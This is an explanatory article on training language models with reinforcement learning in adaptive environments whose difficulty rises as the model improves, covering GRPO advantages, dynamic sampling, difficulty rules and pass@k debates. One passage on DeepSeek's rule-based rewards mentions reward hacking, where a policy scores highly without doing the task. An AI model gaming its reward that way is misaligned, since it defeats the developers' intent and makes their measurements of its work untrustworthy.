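# Training language models in environments that get harder as they improve: unbounded difficulty and supervision at the edge of ability

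## From fixed problem sets to adaptive environments

Adaptive environments are programs that generate practice problems for a language model, check its answers, and raise the difficulty as it improves. They are used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each one, and shifts towards whatever earned more. In the past few years, AI developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics, programming and other kinds of reasoning. Most of that training has used a fixed collection of problems, which teaches a model very little once it can solve nearly all of them. Adaptive environments are one proposed remedy, but it is not yet known how long they will keep working as models grow stronger.

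### Learning from checked answers

To supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, chatbot developers usually train a reward model, a second neural network that estimates how much people would like a given answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The function returns a fixed positive number (10 in *Tulu 3*) if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For a school mathematics problem, it extracts the final number from the language model's text and compares it with the known solution.

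Here is one invented problem going through the process, with the settings of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning models. How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are multiples of 3 but not of 5? There are 333 multiples of 3, and 66 of them are also multiples of 5, so the answer is 267. The language model in training (the policy, in the field's vocabulary) makes 16 complete attempts at the question, each one a rollout. The attempts differ because a language model draws each next word at random from a range of likely ones. Say that four of the sixteen reach 267 and the rest go wrong: some forget the second condition and answer 333, others subtract all 200 multiples of 5 and answer 133. A program finds the final answer in each rollout, which the policy has to put in an agreed place, and assigns 1 to the four correct rollouts and 0 to the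 other twelve. (DeepSeek added a second reward for keeping the reasoning inside set markers, which this example ignores.)

To update the policy, the training algorithm first subtracts the mean of the sixteen rewards (0.25) from each reward and divides by their standard deviation (about 0.43). This gives a score, called the advantage, of +1.73 for a correct rollout and −0.58 for a wrong one. The algorithm then adjusts the network to make the text of the four correct rollouts more probable and the text of the twelve wrong ones less probable, in line with those scores, and it caps how far a single update can move the policy. Training uses no model solutions and does not grade the intermediate reasoning. One step of DeepSeek's training handled 32 questions like this, or 512 rollouts, and the run that produced its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, lasted 10,400 steps.

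DeepSeek preferred rules to a reward model here because its researchers had observed that reward models are prone to reward hacking in long training runs. In reward hacking, the policy finds ways to score highly without doing the task as intended. Checking a numerical answer against the known correct answer leaves less room for that.

If all sixteen rollouts on a problem are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if all sixteen are wrong. Learning therefore depends on the solve rate p, the probability that a single rollout on a given problem succeeds. The policy learns from problems with p somewhere between 0 and 1, and the problems it solves sometimes but not reliably are its capability frontier.

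### How a fixed set runs out

Training moves that frontier. A problem with p of one quarter today may have p close to 1 after a few hundred steps and drop out of use, while the model starts to occasionally solve problems that once seemed out of reach. A fixed set eventually runs out of these harder problems. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe this as a mismatch between a dataset's fixed difficulty and the learner's changing proficiency.

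Much of the evidence comes from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which the chip-maker NVIDIA built to find out what very long reinforcement learning can do. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an earlier model in the same line, describes the problem set: 40,000 competition mathematics problems, 24,000 programming problems, 25,000 science questions, 37,000 logic puzzles and 10,000 exercises in following precise instructions, about 136,000 in total. For the science questions, the team started with a public collection of 274,000, removed those without a recoverable solution, had GPT-4o judge whether DeepSeek-R1's answer agreed with the source's, and kept fewer than one in ten.

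*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026), which later proposed adaptive environments as the way forward, reports that training on this set took more than 20,000 hours of computing on NVIDIA's H100 chips. In August 2025, NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reported that accuracy was still rising after 3,000 steps. That had changed by October. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, resumed training from the 3,000-step model with the same recipe and obtained the last two rows below. The 2,000-step row, from NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, belongs to an earlier version of the recipe, so the comparison with it is rough.

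| Training steps | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60.14 | 51.43 | 59.06 |
| 3,000 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 3,225 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 3,535 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |

The mathematics score rose by a point and a half between 2,000 and 3,000 steps and by a third of a point in the next 535. The puzzle score rose, then lost most of that gain. Code fits this pattern less well, since its score rose slightly more in the last 535 steps than in the thousand before them. Still, the gains had become very small for the amount of training. Liu and colleagues count about 10.4 million rollouts over those 535 steps. At 16 rollouts per problem, that is some 650,000 draws from a set of 136,000 problems, or nearly five more passes through the set.

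Zeng and colleagues measured the same stall on six other reasoning benchmarks, where 3,600 more GPU hours of training on the original problems raised the average score by 0.49 points. Liu and colleagues ran the first 225 extra steps on 64 GPUs in 56.3 hours, which is also about 3,600 GPU hours. The 0.49-point gain was therefore very probably measured at 3,225 steps, when the model's mathematics and puzzle scores were at their highest.

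In the literature, saturation means that more training on the same problems brings almost no gain. Those problems can still have something to teach the model. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512, using the same 3,000-step model and the same five families of task, the scores began to climb again. After 191 steps they reached 63.03 in mathematics, 54.20 in code and 63.09 on the puzzles. Part of the explanation is probability. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred tries, 16 rollouts will include a success about 15% of the time, and 512 rollouts will include one about 99% of the time. Liu and colleagues also filtered out problems whose rollouts were all right or all wrong, and found that 41% of samples survived the filter with 16 rollouts, against 62% with 512.

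The plateau therefore had at least two causes, the problem set and too few rollouts per problem, and the authors attribute it to the second. A model can stop improving on a problem set it could still learn from. But more rollouts help only with problems the policy finds very hard, and as the policy improves, problems it nearly always solves make up a growing share of any fixed set. On some benchmarks, neither 16 nor 512 rollouts brought consistent gains. These results come from one small model and are weak evidence of where a much larger one would plateau.

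### Problems from a program

The 37,000 logic puzzles in NVIDIA's problem set came from Reasoning Gym, a library of roughly a hundred small programs that produce puzzles on demand and score the answers. The team saved the programs' output and trained on it, so the puzzles became another fixed set, although the programs could have kept producing new ones indefinitely.

Zeng and colleagues instead keep the programs running during training. Their method, reinforcement learning with adaptive verifiable environments (RLVE), is built from verifiable environments, each defined as a triple E = (I, P, R). The input template I is the wording of a question with blanks in it, the problem generator P is a program that fills the blanks at random, and the verifier R is a program that turns an answer into a reward. Each environment also has a difficulty level d, a whole number that starts at 0 and has no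 upper limit. The generator uses d to set how hard each problem is.

Sorting is the simplest of their examples. The template asks the policy to sort a list of numbers in ascending order and write the result on one line, separated by spaces. At level d, the generator produces a list of roughly 3 × 1.1^d random numbers, which gives three numbers at level 0, about eight at level 10, about twenty at level 20, and about 350 at level 50. The verifier sorts the same list with an ordinary program and compares the results. An answer that it cannot read as a list of numbers earns −1, and a list of the wrong length earns −0.5. Otherwise the reward is (x/N)^10, where N is the length of the list and x is the number of positions that hold the right number. Because of the tenth power, a policy that sorts eight numbers but swaps two neighbours gets six positions right and earns only about 0.06, compared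 with 1 for a perfect answer.

Zeng and colleagues compare teaching a language model to sort, which any computer does perfectly, to teaching a pupil to multiply by hand even though calculators exist. The model may not run code, so it has to carry out the procedure in its written reasoning, and the hope is that the habits it forms there are useful on other tasks. The 400 environments they wrote by hand have the same purpose, and include Sudoku, integration, and many tasks adapted from programming competitions.

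A generator removes the need to collect problems one at a time, but it does not by itself prevent saturation. At level 0, the sorting environment produces lists of three numbers for as long as it runs, and a policy that can already sort three numbers will learn nothing from them. Zeng and colleagues use "unbounded" for both the number of problems and their difficulty, but difficulty is what matters for saturation. An environment is static if its mix of levels never changes, however many problems it generates. An adaptive environment shifts the mix towards harder levels as the policy's measured performance improves. In RLVE, the top level rises by one each time the policy does well enough on the current top level.

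Curricula that adapt to the learner are much older than language models. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) traces them in machine learning to a 1985 experiment in which a controller learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, starting with long, light poles and moving on to shorter, heavier ones. By 2020, many methods chose training tasks to match the abilities of game-playing and robotic systems.

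RLVE adds a call for research on environments in which data collection is "inherently scalable", difficulty is unbounded, and the training signal keeps adapting "right at the model's capability frontier". In a talk also titled *RLVE*, Zeng (2026) says this frontier keeps moving while developers build the model, so the work of finding useful problems never ends. To support the call, Zeng and colleagues report benchmark gains well above those from continuing the original ProRL training from the same model.

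Gains from one training run don't show whether the signal can keep pace indefinitely, though. That requires five conditions, and training stalls if any one of them fails. First, harder problems have to exist. A list to be sorted can always grow by one more number, but a longer list may take more steps but no new skill, and the sorted answer still has to fit within the length that a model can write. Second, the policy has to be able to learn from the harder problems, which means sometimes succeeding at each new level before mastering it. Third, something has to check the answers. A few lines of code can check a sorted list, but no such program exists for judging an essay. Fourth, skill on generated problems has to carry over to tasks that people care about. Fifth, the whole process, from writing the environments to running the rollouts, has to stay affordable as the problems get harder.

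## Which problems teach the model anything

A harder problem is useful only if the policy sometimes solves it, and the reason lies in the arithmetic that turns rewards into updates. The algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and which many later methods modify. Its advantage is the score worked out for the counting problem above, now written for any number of attempts. If the policy makes n attempts and attempt i earns the reward r_i, the advantage of that attempt is

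A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the n rewards and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the mean.

When every reward is 1 or 0, the advantages depend only on k, the number of the n attempts that succeed. The mean reward is k/n and the standard deviation is √(k(n − k))/n. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives √((n − k)/k) for a correct attempt and −√(k/(n − k)) for a wrong one. With four successes in sixteen attempts, these are +1.73 and −0.58. If k is 0 or n, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Training code adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is exactly zero. The n attempts still take as much computing as any others.

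### How often the attempts disagree

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n succeed with probability p^n and all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the group is mixed, and so can teach something, is what remains:

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

| Solve rate p | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
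| 0.9 or 0.1 | 57% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 99% |
| 0.999 or 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 40% |

The formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p, so a problem that the policy solves 99 times in 100 is as unlikely to teach it anything as one that it solves once in 100. But the hard problem may become learnable as the policy improves on other problems, while the easy one will only get easier.

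Once p, the model's chance of solving a given question, is fixed, separate random attempts by the same model at that question succeed or fail independently. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) warns that assuming independence is optimistic because attempts at one question tend to fail in similar ways, but p already reflects that tendency. A bigger practical difficulty is that p is unknown in advance, and a handful of attempts gives only a rough estimate of it.

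Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, to see how many fall at the extremes. Each problem comes with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved it in 64 attempts. With groups of 8 rollouts, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and with groups of 16, 32% would give none. Llama solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4.0% of them never. Bay and Yearick also drew groups of 8 directly from the recorded attempts and got 43%, but this is a weak check because both figures come from the same 64 attempts.

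These numbers describe a model whose ability is fixed. Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 problems, with a single adjustable number for the policy's ability on each one. The share of groups without a signal rose towards 100% as the simulated policy mastered its problems, a small-scale example of how a fixed problem set saturates. In the simulation, practice on one problem cannot help with another. A real network shares its parameters across all problems, so hard problems could come within its reach while it masters the easy ones.

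### Filtering out the groups that agree

Zeng and colleagues track this during training with the effective prompt ratio, the percentage of problems whose rollouts do not all receive the same reward. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Base on sorting and on multiplication. When they kept the difficulty between levels 0 and 1, the ratio eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. When they spread the difficulty over levels 0 to 100, the ratio stayed above zero but well below where it was with adaptive difficulty, because most problems were too hard.

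The training batch can be filled with useful problems even when the ratio is low. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a variant of GRPO with a step called dynamic sampling, which generates rollouts for more problems than the batch needs, discards every problem whose attempts are all right or all wrong, and repeats until the batch is full. Zeng and colleagues use this variant, generating 16 rollouts for each of 384 problems at a time to fill a batch of 128.

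If more than a third of the problems give a mixed result, one round is enough. At a ratio of 10%, each round yields about 38 usable problems, so the system needs four rounds, or 24,576 rollouts, to train on 2,048. Every update is full of informative problems, but most of the computing goes into rollouts that the system discards. Generating rollouts is usually the slowest part of this kind of training, so each step gets slower as the ratio falls.

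Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with several methods, giving each 256,000 rollouts. In their test task, DICE, the model must give the exact probability of an outcome when someone rolls several many-sided dice. Dynamic sampling reached 25.4% accuracy, while drawing difficulty settings at random from the same fixed pool reached 31.9%. The four runs of dynamic sampling varied by about six points, so this is poor evidence that it does harm, but there is no sign that it helps when the rollouts it discards are included in the total.

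A second complaint about the filter is that it works against hard problems. According to *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), giving every problem the same number of rollouts makes hard problems almost certain to show no success, so the filter steers training towards a narrow band of middling difficulty. At 16 rollouts, a problem with p = 0.01 is indeed filtered out 85% of the time. However, ordinary GRPO also learns nothing from groups in which every rollout is wrong, so the filter doesn't cause the loss. The cause is the fixed number of rollouts, which *Reinforce-Ada* proposes varying from problem to problem. Bay and Yearick calculate that a problem with p = 0.5 needs 11 rollouts for its average update to reach 95% of what a very large group would give, while one with p = 0.05 needs 69.

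### Two ways to value a problem

Filtering treats every mixed group as equally good. Two finer measures are in use, and both rank problems by how much the policy stands to gain from them.

In *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) score problems by p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of solving the problem. They call this score learnability. It is the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome, and it is highest at p = 0.5 and falls equally on both sides. The intuition is that an update needs both a success to reinforce and a failure to compare it with. Foster and colleagues found that batches drawn at random from a dataset consistently had low learnability.

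The other measure is regret, the gap between the reward that could be had on a problem and the reward that the policy gets. The reward that could be had is usually unknown, so Faro and colleagues estimate it from the rollouts. If at least one of the n attempts succeeds, they count the problem as solvable and set the obtainable reward at 1. Otherwise they set it at 0. They then subtract the fraction of attempts that succeeded. Since the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the regret is on average

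1 − (1 − p)^n − p

The curve peaks where its slope is zero, which is where n(1 − p)^(n−1) = 1. For 8 rollouts that gives p ≈ 0.26.

| Solve rate p | Learnability | Regret with 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Learnability gives the same score to a problem that the policy solves one time in ten and one that it solves nine times in ten. Regret scores the first much higher, because the policy still has 90 points of accuracy to gain there and only 10 on the other. The solve rate at which regret peaks depends on the number of rollouts. It is about 0.17 with 16 rollouts and about 0.01 with 512, so by this measure a trainer with more compute should aim at harder problems.

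When a program generates a problem together with its answer, the problem is known to be solvable, so the true regret is 1 − p, which is largest on problems the policy never solves. Faro and colleagues assign those problems a regret of zero. This is sensible for choosing what to train on, because the policy can't learn from them yet, but it means the estimate doesn't separate impossible problems from ones the policy would solve on its hundredth try.

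On a fixed pool of problems, the choice of measure made little difference. A good ranking helps little when none of the problems would teach the model much. In the DICE experiment, sampling by regret reached 31.2%, sampling by the size of the advantages 33.3%, and random sampling, as above, 31.9%. Faro and colleagues' own method, which also uses regret but keeps creating new difficulty settings, reached 71.8%.

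### How strongly a single success counts

When some attempts at a hard problem succeed and others fail, the size of the resulting update depends on how the algorithm scales the advantages. Bay and Yearick show that, for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update from one problem equals σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, multiplied by a direction that points from the average wrong attempt towards the average correct one. With 8 rollouts, σ is 0.5 when four succeed and 0.33 when only one does, so a problem solved once moves the network about two thirds as strongly as an evenly split one, other things being equal. With 16 rollouts, a single success moves it about half as strongly as an even split.

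Dividing by the standard deviation gives hard problems more weight, but still less than problems the model solves half the time. Without the division, the update would be proportional to σ², and a problem solved once in eight attempts would get 44% of the weight of one solved half the time. The division raises that to 66%, so it is only partly fair to blame it for the imbalance, as is sometimes done.

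*Harder Is Better* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) divides by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the rewards from their mean, instead of the standard deviation. Faro and colleagues do the same. For k successes in n attempts, the mean absolute deviation is 2k(n − k)/n², which is exactly 2σ². It therefore cancels the σ² in the undivided update, so every mixed group produces an update of the same strength. The one correct attempt in eight now has an advantage of +4, up from +2.65. But a problem solved seven times in eight gets just as large a boost, even though the policy has nearly mastered it.

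Whether this emphasis helps depends on how many hard problems remain. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) reports experiments that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems. When the training set contained only the harder levels, dividing by each problem's standard deviation worked better than dividing by a single figure for the whole batch, which worked better than not dividing at all. When the training set also included the easier levels and the model could already solve most of it, the three methods differed by no more than the random variation between runs.

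Two other 2026 methods change the weights more directly. In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that dynamic sampling distorts learning on hard problems. They calculate that at p = 0.1 with 8 rollouts, the filter multiplies the average advantage of a wrong attempt by 1.92 and leaves that of a correct attempt almost unchanged. The policy would then learn mostly to avoid the mistakes it happened to make, and too little from its rare successes. The calculation is correct, but the average grows only because the filter has removed the all-wrong groups, where every advantage was zero. In the remaining groups, each attempt has the same advantage as under GRPO.

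Gan and colleagues' remedy doubles the advantage of a correct attempt whenever fewer than half of the attempts at the problem succeed. After 200 steps of training this way on 17,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters averaged about five percentage points higher on seven mathematics benchmarks than with GRPO, DAPO or a third variant. The paper reports the best checkpoint of each run, which probably inflates the scores of every method. The gain supports giving rare successes extra weight, even if one doubts the theory behind the method.

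Zhou and colleagues are more cautious about the hardest problems. They followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through GRPO training and found that its confidence, the probability it gave to the words it wrote, climbed towards 100% for wrong answers as well as right ones. Easy problems soon stopped producing updates. Their method scores each question by the model's confidence and error rate, then uses the score both to scale the update and to pick questions for a second set of attempts. It favours a "learnable band" in the middle and gives little weight to questions the model has almost no chance of solving. Accuracy on a 500-problem test from MATH rose from 30.63% to 71.54%, but the lower figure is for the model before any reinforcement learning, so the gain doesn't show how much the weighting adds. The relevant evidence for that is a consistent but smaller lead over other training methods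 on twelve benchmarks.

### Problems the policy never solves

No choice of weights helps when none of the model's attempts succeed. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls this region the "dead zone", and it can be large. On one hard set of problems, a model trained with plain GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning cannot take a model out of this zone. They compare a trained model with its base model, the same model before reinforcement learning, on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. The trained model scores higher when k is small, but the base model catches up as k grows, and the trained model often ends up solving a narrower range of problems. They also analyzed the models' text and found that the base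 model could already produce the reasoning paths the trained model used. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did introduce new patterns of reasoning.

On this view, reinforcement learning only raises the probability of solutions the model could already reach. That fits how GRPO works, since it can reinforce only text that the policy itself has generated.

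*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Pass@256 fell by half a point on average. The clearest case was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 500-problem MATH test, where its score with one attempt rose from 9.2 to 12.4 but its pass@256 fell from 73.6 to 55.4. But on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B's pass@256 rose from 12.2 to 36.7.

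NVIDIA's ProRL team has replied that longer and more carefully controlled training widens the range of problems a model can solve. A plausible mechanism is that each update changes a network shared by all problems, so practice on solvable problems can raise p on one the policy has never solved. Once the policy starts to solve that problem, GRPO has successes to reinforce. A short run may end before that happens.

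An adaptive environment also relies on practice at one level to raise the solve rate at the next above zero. Whether each step is small enough matters more than which levels the base model can solve. The DICE results give some support for this. Faro and colleagues' method reached 72.6% on the hard settings and 20.7% on the extra-hard ones, while every standard method stayed below 5.5% on both.

Cai and colleagues tried to extend the range deliberately. They first gave the policy 256 attempts at each training problem, repeated this with three random seeds, and noted on average how many attempts it took to get the first correct answer. This sorted the problems into five bands:

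| Band | Attempts until first success |
|---|---|
| Easy | 1 |
| Medium | 2 to 8 |
| Hard | 9 to 32 |
| Frontier | 33 to 256 |
| Beyond | none in 256 |

They then chose ten problems from the easier edge of Frontier and ten from the easier edge of Beyond, had a teacher model write structured solutions to them, and briefly trained the policy on those solutions. Next they ran GRPO on a range of bands chosen to include enough problems that the policy could sometimes solve. They ran this cycle three times, re-sorting the problems each time.

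Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. Across the five models and three test sets, there were 538 cases in which a base model could not solve a problem in 256 attempts. After training, the models could solve 226 of these but failed in 38 cases where the base model had succeeded, leaving 350 unsolved. Qwen3-8B did better under ordinary reinforcement learning on two of the three tests.

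The gains come partly from the teacher's solutions, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone extends what a model can do. The comparison models had neither the teacher nor the sorting into bands, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The result fits Yue and colleagues' view fairly well, since they also found that learning from a stronger model adds new reasoning. The method is also limited because a developer training the strongest model available has no stronger teacher to use.

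Both sides rely on pass@k, which is a crude measure. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so "unreachable" can only mean that the model succeeds less than about once in k attempts. A problem with p = 0.003 will count as solved in 256 attempts a little over half the time, so chance can put it in either group. Pass@k also counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.0 on AIME 2025 with one attempt and 53.3 with 256, and pass@k cannot show how much of the 53.3 came from sound reasoning.

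A fall in pass@256 may matter little to someone who asks a question once and needs the first answer to be right. It matters more for continued training, because the rare successes that disappear are what the policy would have learned from next.

If a base model fails all k attempts at a problem but succeeds after prolonged training, we can't tell whether its original solve rate was zero or just very low, such as one in ten thousand. Only an original rate of zero would count against Yue and colleagues' strict claim, but either kind of improvement would be enough for an adaptive environment.

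### Credit for part of an answer

Everything so far assumes that each answer is either right or wrong. If the verifier gives partial credit, rollouts can differ in reward before any of them succeeds, and GRPO can learn from those differences.

RLVE's sorting environment gives partial credit, with a reward of (x/N)^10 when x of the N numbers are in the right place. Suppose the policy tries eight times to sort a list of eight numbers. One attempt puts seven numbers in the right place, two put six, two put five and three put four, earning rewards of 0.26, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.001 respectively. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the best attempt an advantage of +2.55. A single perfect answer among seven that earned nothing would have an advantage of +2.65. Because the division rescales whatever differences exist within the group, the best failed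 attempt is reinforced almost as strongly as a correct answer would be.

The tenth power penalizes small mistakes less as lists grow. Swapping two neighbours in a list of eight removes nearly all of the reward, but the same mistake in a list of 350 still gets a reward of 0.94. At high levels, a perfect answer therefore receives barely more reward than one with a small mistake, although dividing by the group's spread restores some of the difference when most attempts are nearly right.

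Many environments have no sensible notion of partial success. RLVE's Sudoku and integration environments give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that the verifier cannot parse. This makes the effective prompt ratio slightly misleading. If fifteen attempts at a Sudoku are wrong and one cannot be parsed, the rewards differ, so the problem counts as effective under Zeng and colleagues' definition, even though the policy can only learn from it to format its answer properly. *DAPO* uses a stricter condition, keeping a problem only if some attempts are correct and some are not.

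Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, used partial credit to test the claim that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond the base model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Before training, the model found the answer, 117, in 3.9% of 128 samples. Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised this to 10.2%. When another model judged the reasoning and gave credit for each of five intermediate results, accuracy rose to 92.2%.

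They conclude that the supposed ceiling comes from all-or-nothing rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. Their results support a narrower claim. The model's starting success rate of 3.9% is low, but high enough that a group of 16 rollouts will often include a correct answer. They also tested a version they had first trained to avoid the right answer, so that it began at 0%. Partial credit raised that model's average reward to about 0.6, so it was learning some of the intermediate steps, but it never produced the correct answer.

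A starting solve rate does not determine the outcome by itself, either. In a simpler task from the same study, reproducing a line from a film, Qwen2-7B began at 3.5% and reached 99.9% with only a right-or-wrong reward. On that task, a model that already produced the line fairly often ended up less exact when Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses than when they rewarded only perfect copies.

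Clay and colleagues could list the five steps worth rewarding in that one AIME problem because they knew the solution. An environment that produces thousands of different problems needs a rule that measures progress on all of them, such as counting the numbers in the right place. Without such a rule, the policy has to find its first complete success by chance, so each new level must be close enough to the last for a chance success to occur within the rollouts the policy gets.

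## Rules that raise the difficulty

RLVE decides when to add a harder level by counting successes. Each environment keeps its own range of levels and its own two counters, and follows the same procedure:

1. Training starts with level 0 alone.
2. For each new problem, the environment picks a level at random from its current range, with equal chances.
3. If the problem comes from the top level of the range, one counter adds up the policy's attempts and the other adds up the correct ones.
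4. After each training step, the environment looks at whether it has recorded enough attempts for a check. If it has, and at least 90% of them were correct, the top level rises by one.
5. Both counters return to zero after every check, whatever the result. Once the range holds more than four levels, the bottom level rises too, so that the range stays four levels wide.

Suppose a sorting environment has reached levels 2 to 5 and the policy makes 16 rollouts per problem. The environment checks accuracy only after eight times that many attempts at level 5, which is 128 attempts from just eight problems. To pass, the policy must get 90 per cent right, which means at least 116. If it gets 112, the range stays the same and the count restarts. If it gets 118 on the next eight problems, the range becomes 3 to 6.

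Once the range is four levels wide, three quarters of the problems come from levels the policy has already passed. As the policy keeps improving on those levels, fewer of their problems give mixed results, so most of the useful signal comes from the top one or two levels.

Difficulty rises more slowly in each environment when more environments share the training. Zeng and colleagues generate 384 problems at a time. With a single environment, about 96 of those come from the top level, so a check happens at every step and uses about 1,500 attempts. With 256 environments, each one generates a top-level problem about once in three rounds, and collecting the eight needed for a check takes about 21 rounds. At one round per step, an environment that passed every check could reach only about level 20 in 400 steps. A policy that could already solve level 30 would first have to work through thirty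 levels of easy problems. Dynamic sampling would speed this up somewhat, because the extra problems it generates presumably count towards the checks, but the policy would learn nothing from most of those rollouts.

### Passing by luck

A policy can also pass a check that it doesn't deserve to pass. If its attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least 116 out of 128 right depends only on its solve rate at the top level:

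| True solve rate | Chance of passing one check | Average number of checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.09% | about 1,100 |
| 85% | 4.3% | 23 |
| 90% | 48% | 2 |
| 95% | 99% | 1 |

A policy stuck at 85% has an even chance of passing within 16 checks. An environment trained alongside 255 others gets about 16 checks in 400 steps, so a long run will probably promote the policy even if it never improves. With a single environment and 1,500 attempts per check, chance has almost no effect on promotion.

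In practice the attempts aren't independent, since 16 at a time share a problem and some problems at a given level are harder than others. In the extreme case, a policy always solves 85% of the problems at a level and never solves the rest. It passes when it can solve all eight problems in a check, which has a probability of 0.85^8, or 27%. For a stronger policy that always solves 95% of the problems and never solves the others, the same clustering lowers the chance of passing from 99% to 66%.

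An early promotion does little harm by itself, because the three levels below stay in the range. The bigger problem is that the range never moves down. A policy can lose a skill while it trains on other things, and if all four levels become too hard for it, the environment will keep using its full share of the rollouts while the policy learns nothing from them.

A rule that can lower the difficulty as well as raise it avoids this. *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao et al., 2026) steers each environment towards a target accuracy. After each step, the difficulty changes by a small constant times the gap between the policy's accuracy and the target. The difficulty can be fractional. At 2.3, for example, a batch of ten problems has seven at level 2 and three at level 3. The accuracy estimate is very noisy because each step uses one problem per environment and eight rollouts. Lucky rollouts raise the difficulty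 and unlucky ones lower it, so the errors roughly cancel over many steps, whereas under RLVE's rule luck can only raise it.

SCALER also replaces environments that have stopped being useful. It trains on 64 at a time from a pool of 2,739, and swaps one out when its difficulty has stopped rising over the last ten steps, when the policy has scored zero on it for five steps in a row, or when the environment has spent five steps at its highest level. RLVE's environments have no highest level. Environments that are swapped out go back into the pool and may be used again later, when the policy is stronger.

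On five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 54.25 after training with SCALER and 53.52 after training with RLVE. The 1.7-billion-parameter version averaged 40.18 with SCALER and 37.80 with RLVE. The two methods also used different environments, so these results don't show that SCALER's rule is better. In a more direct test, the policy did worse when difficulty levels were chosen at random instead of by SCALER's controller. This supports adapting the difficulty in some way, but doesn't favour one rule over another.

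### Adaptive against static ranges

Zeng and colleagues ran a similar test of RLVE. They trained separately on sorting and multiplication, using the adaptive rule and the static ranges of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 described earlier, plus a static range of 0 to 20. They measured accuracy on 4,000 new problems from the training environment, spread evenly over levels 0 to 19, and on 2,500 problems from 50 environments not used in training.

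The policy stalled on the narrowest range and learned slowly on the widest, in line with the ranges' effective prompt ratios. The range from 0 to 20 should have had an advantage on the first test, because its levels matched the test's almost exactly, but the adaptive rule did as well or better.

The range from 0 to 100 was a weak baseline on sorting because it included lists too long for the policy to write out. By the environment's formula, a list at level 100 has about 41,000 numbers, but the policy could write at most 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. The useful comparison is with the range from 0 to 20, which shows that the adaptive rule can match a well-chosen range without anyone having to choose it.

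Choosing a good difficulty range by hand is feasible for one environment but not for hundreds, because each has its own scale, and level 5 may be trivial in one and far too hard in another. To show this, Zeng and colleagues trained four models with adaptive difficulty on 256 environments at once. By step 400, the top level reached ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. They then trained the same models with a static range of 0 to 20 in every environment, which covered all the levels used in the adaptive runs. The adaptive runs consistently did better on the 50 held-out environments.

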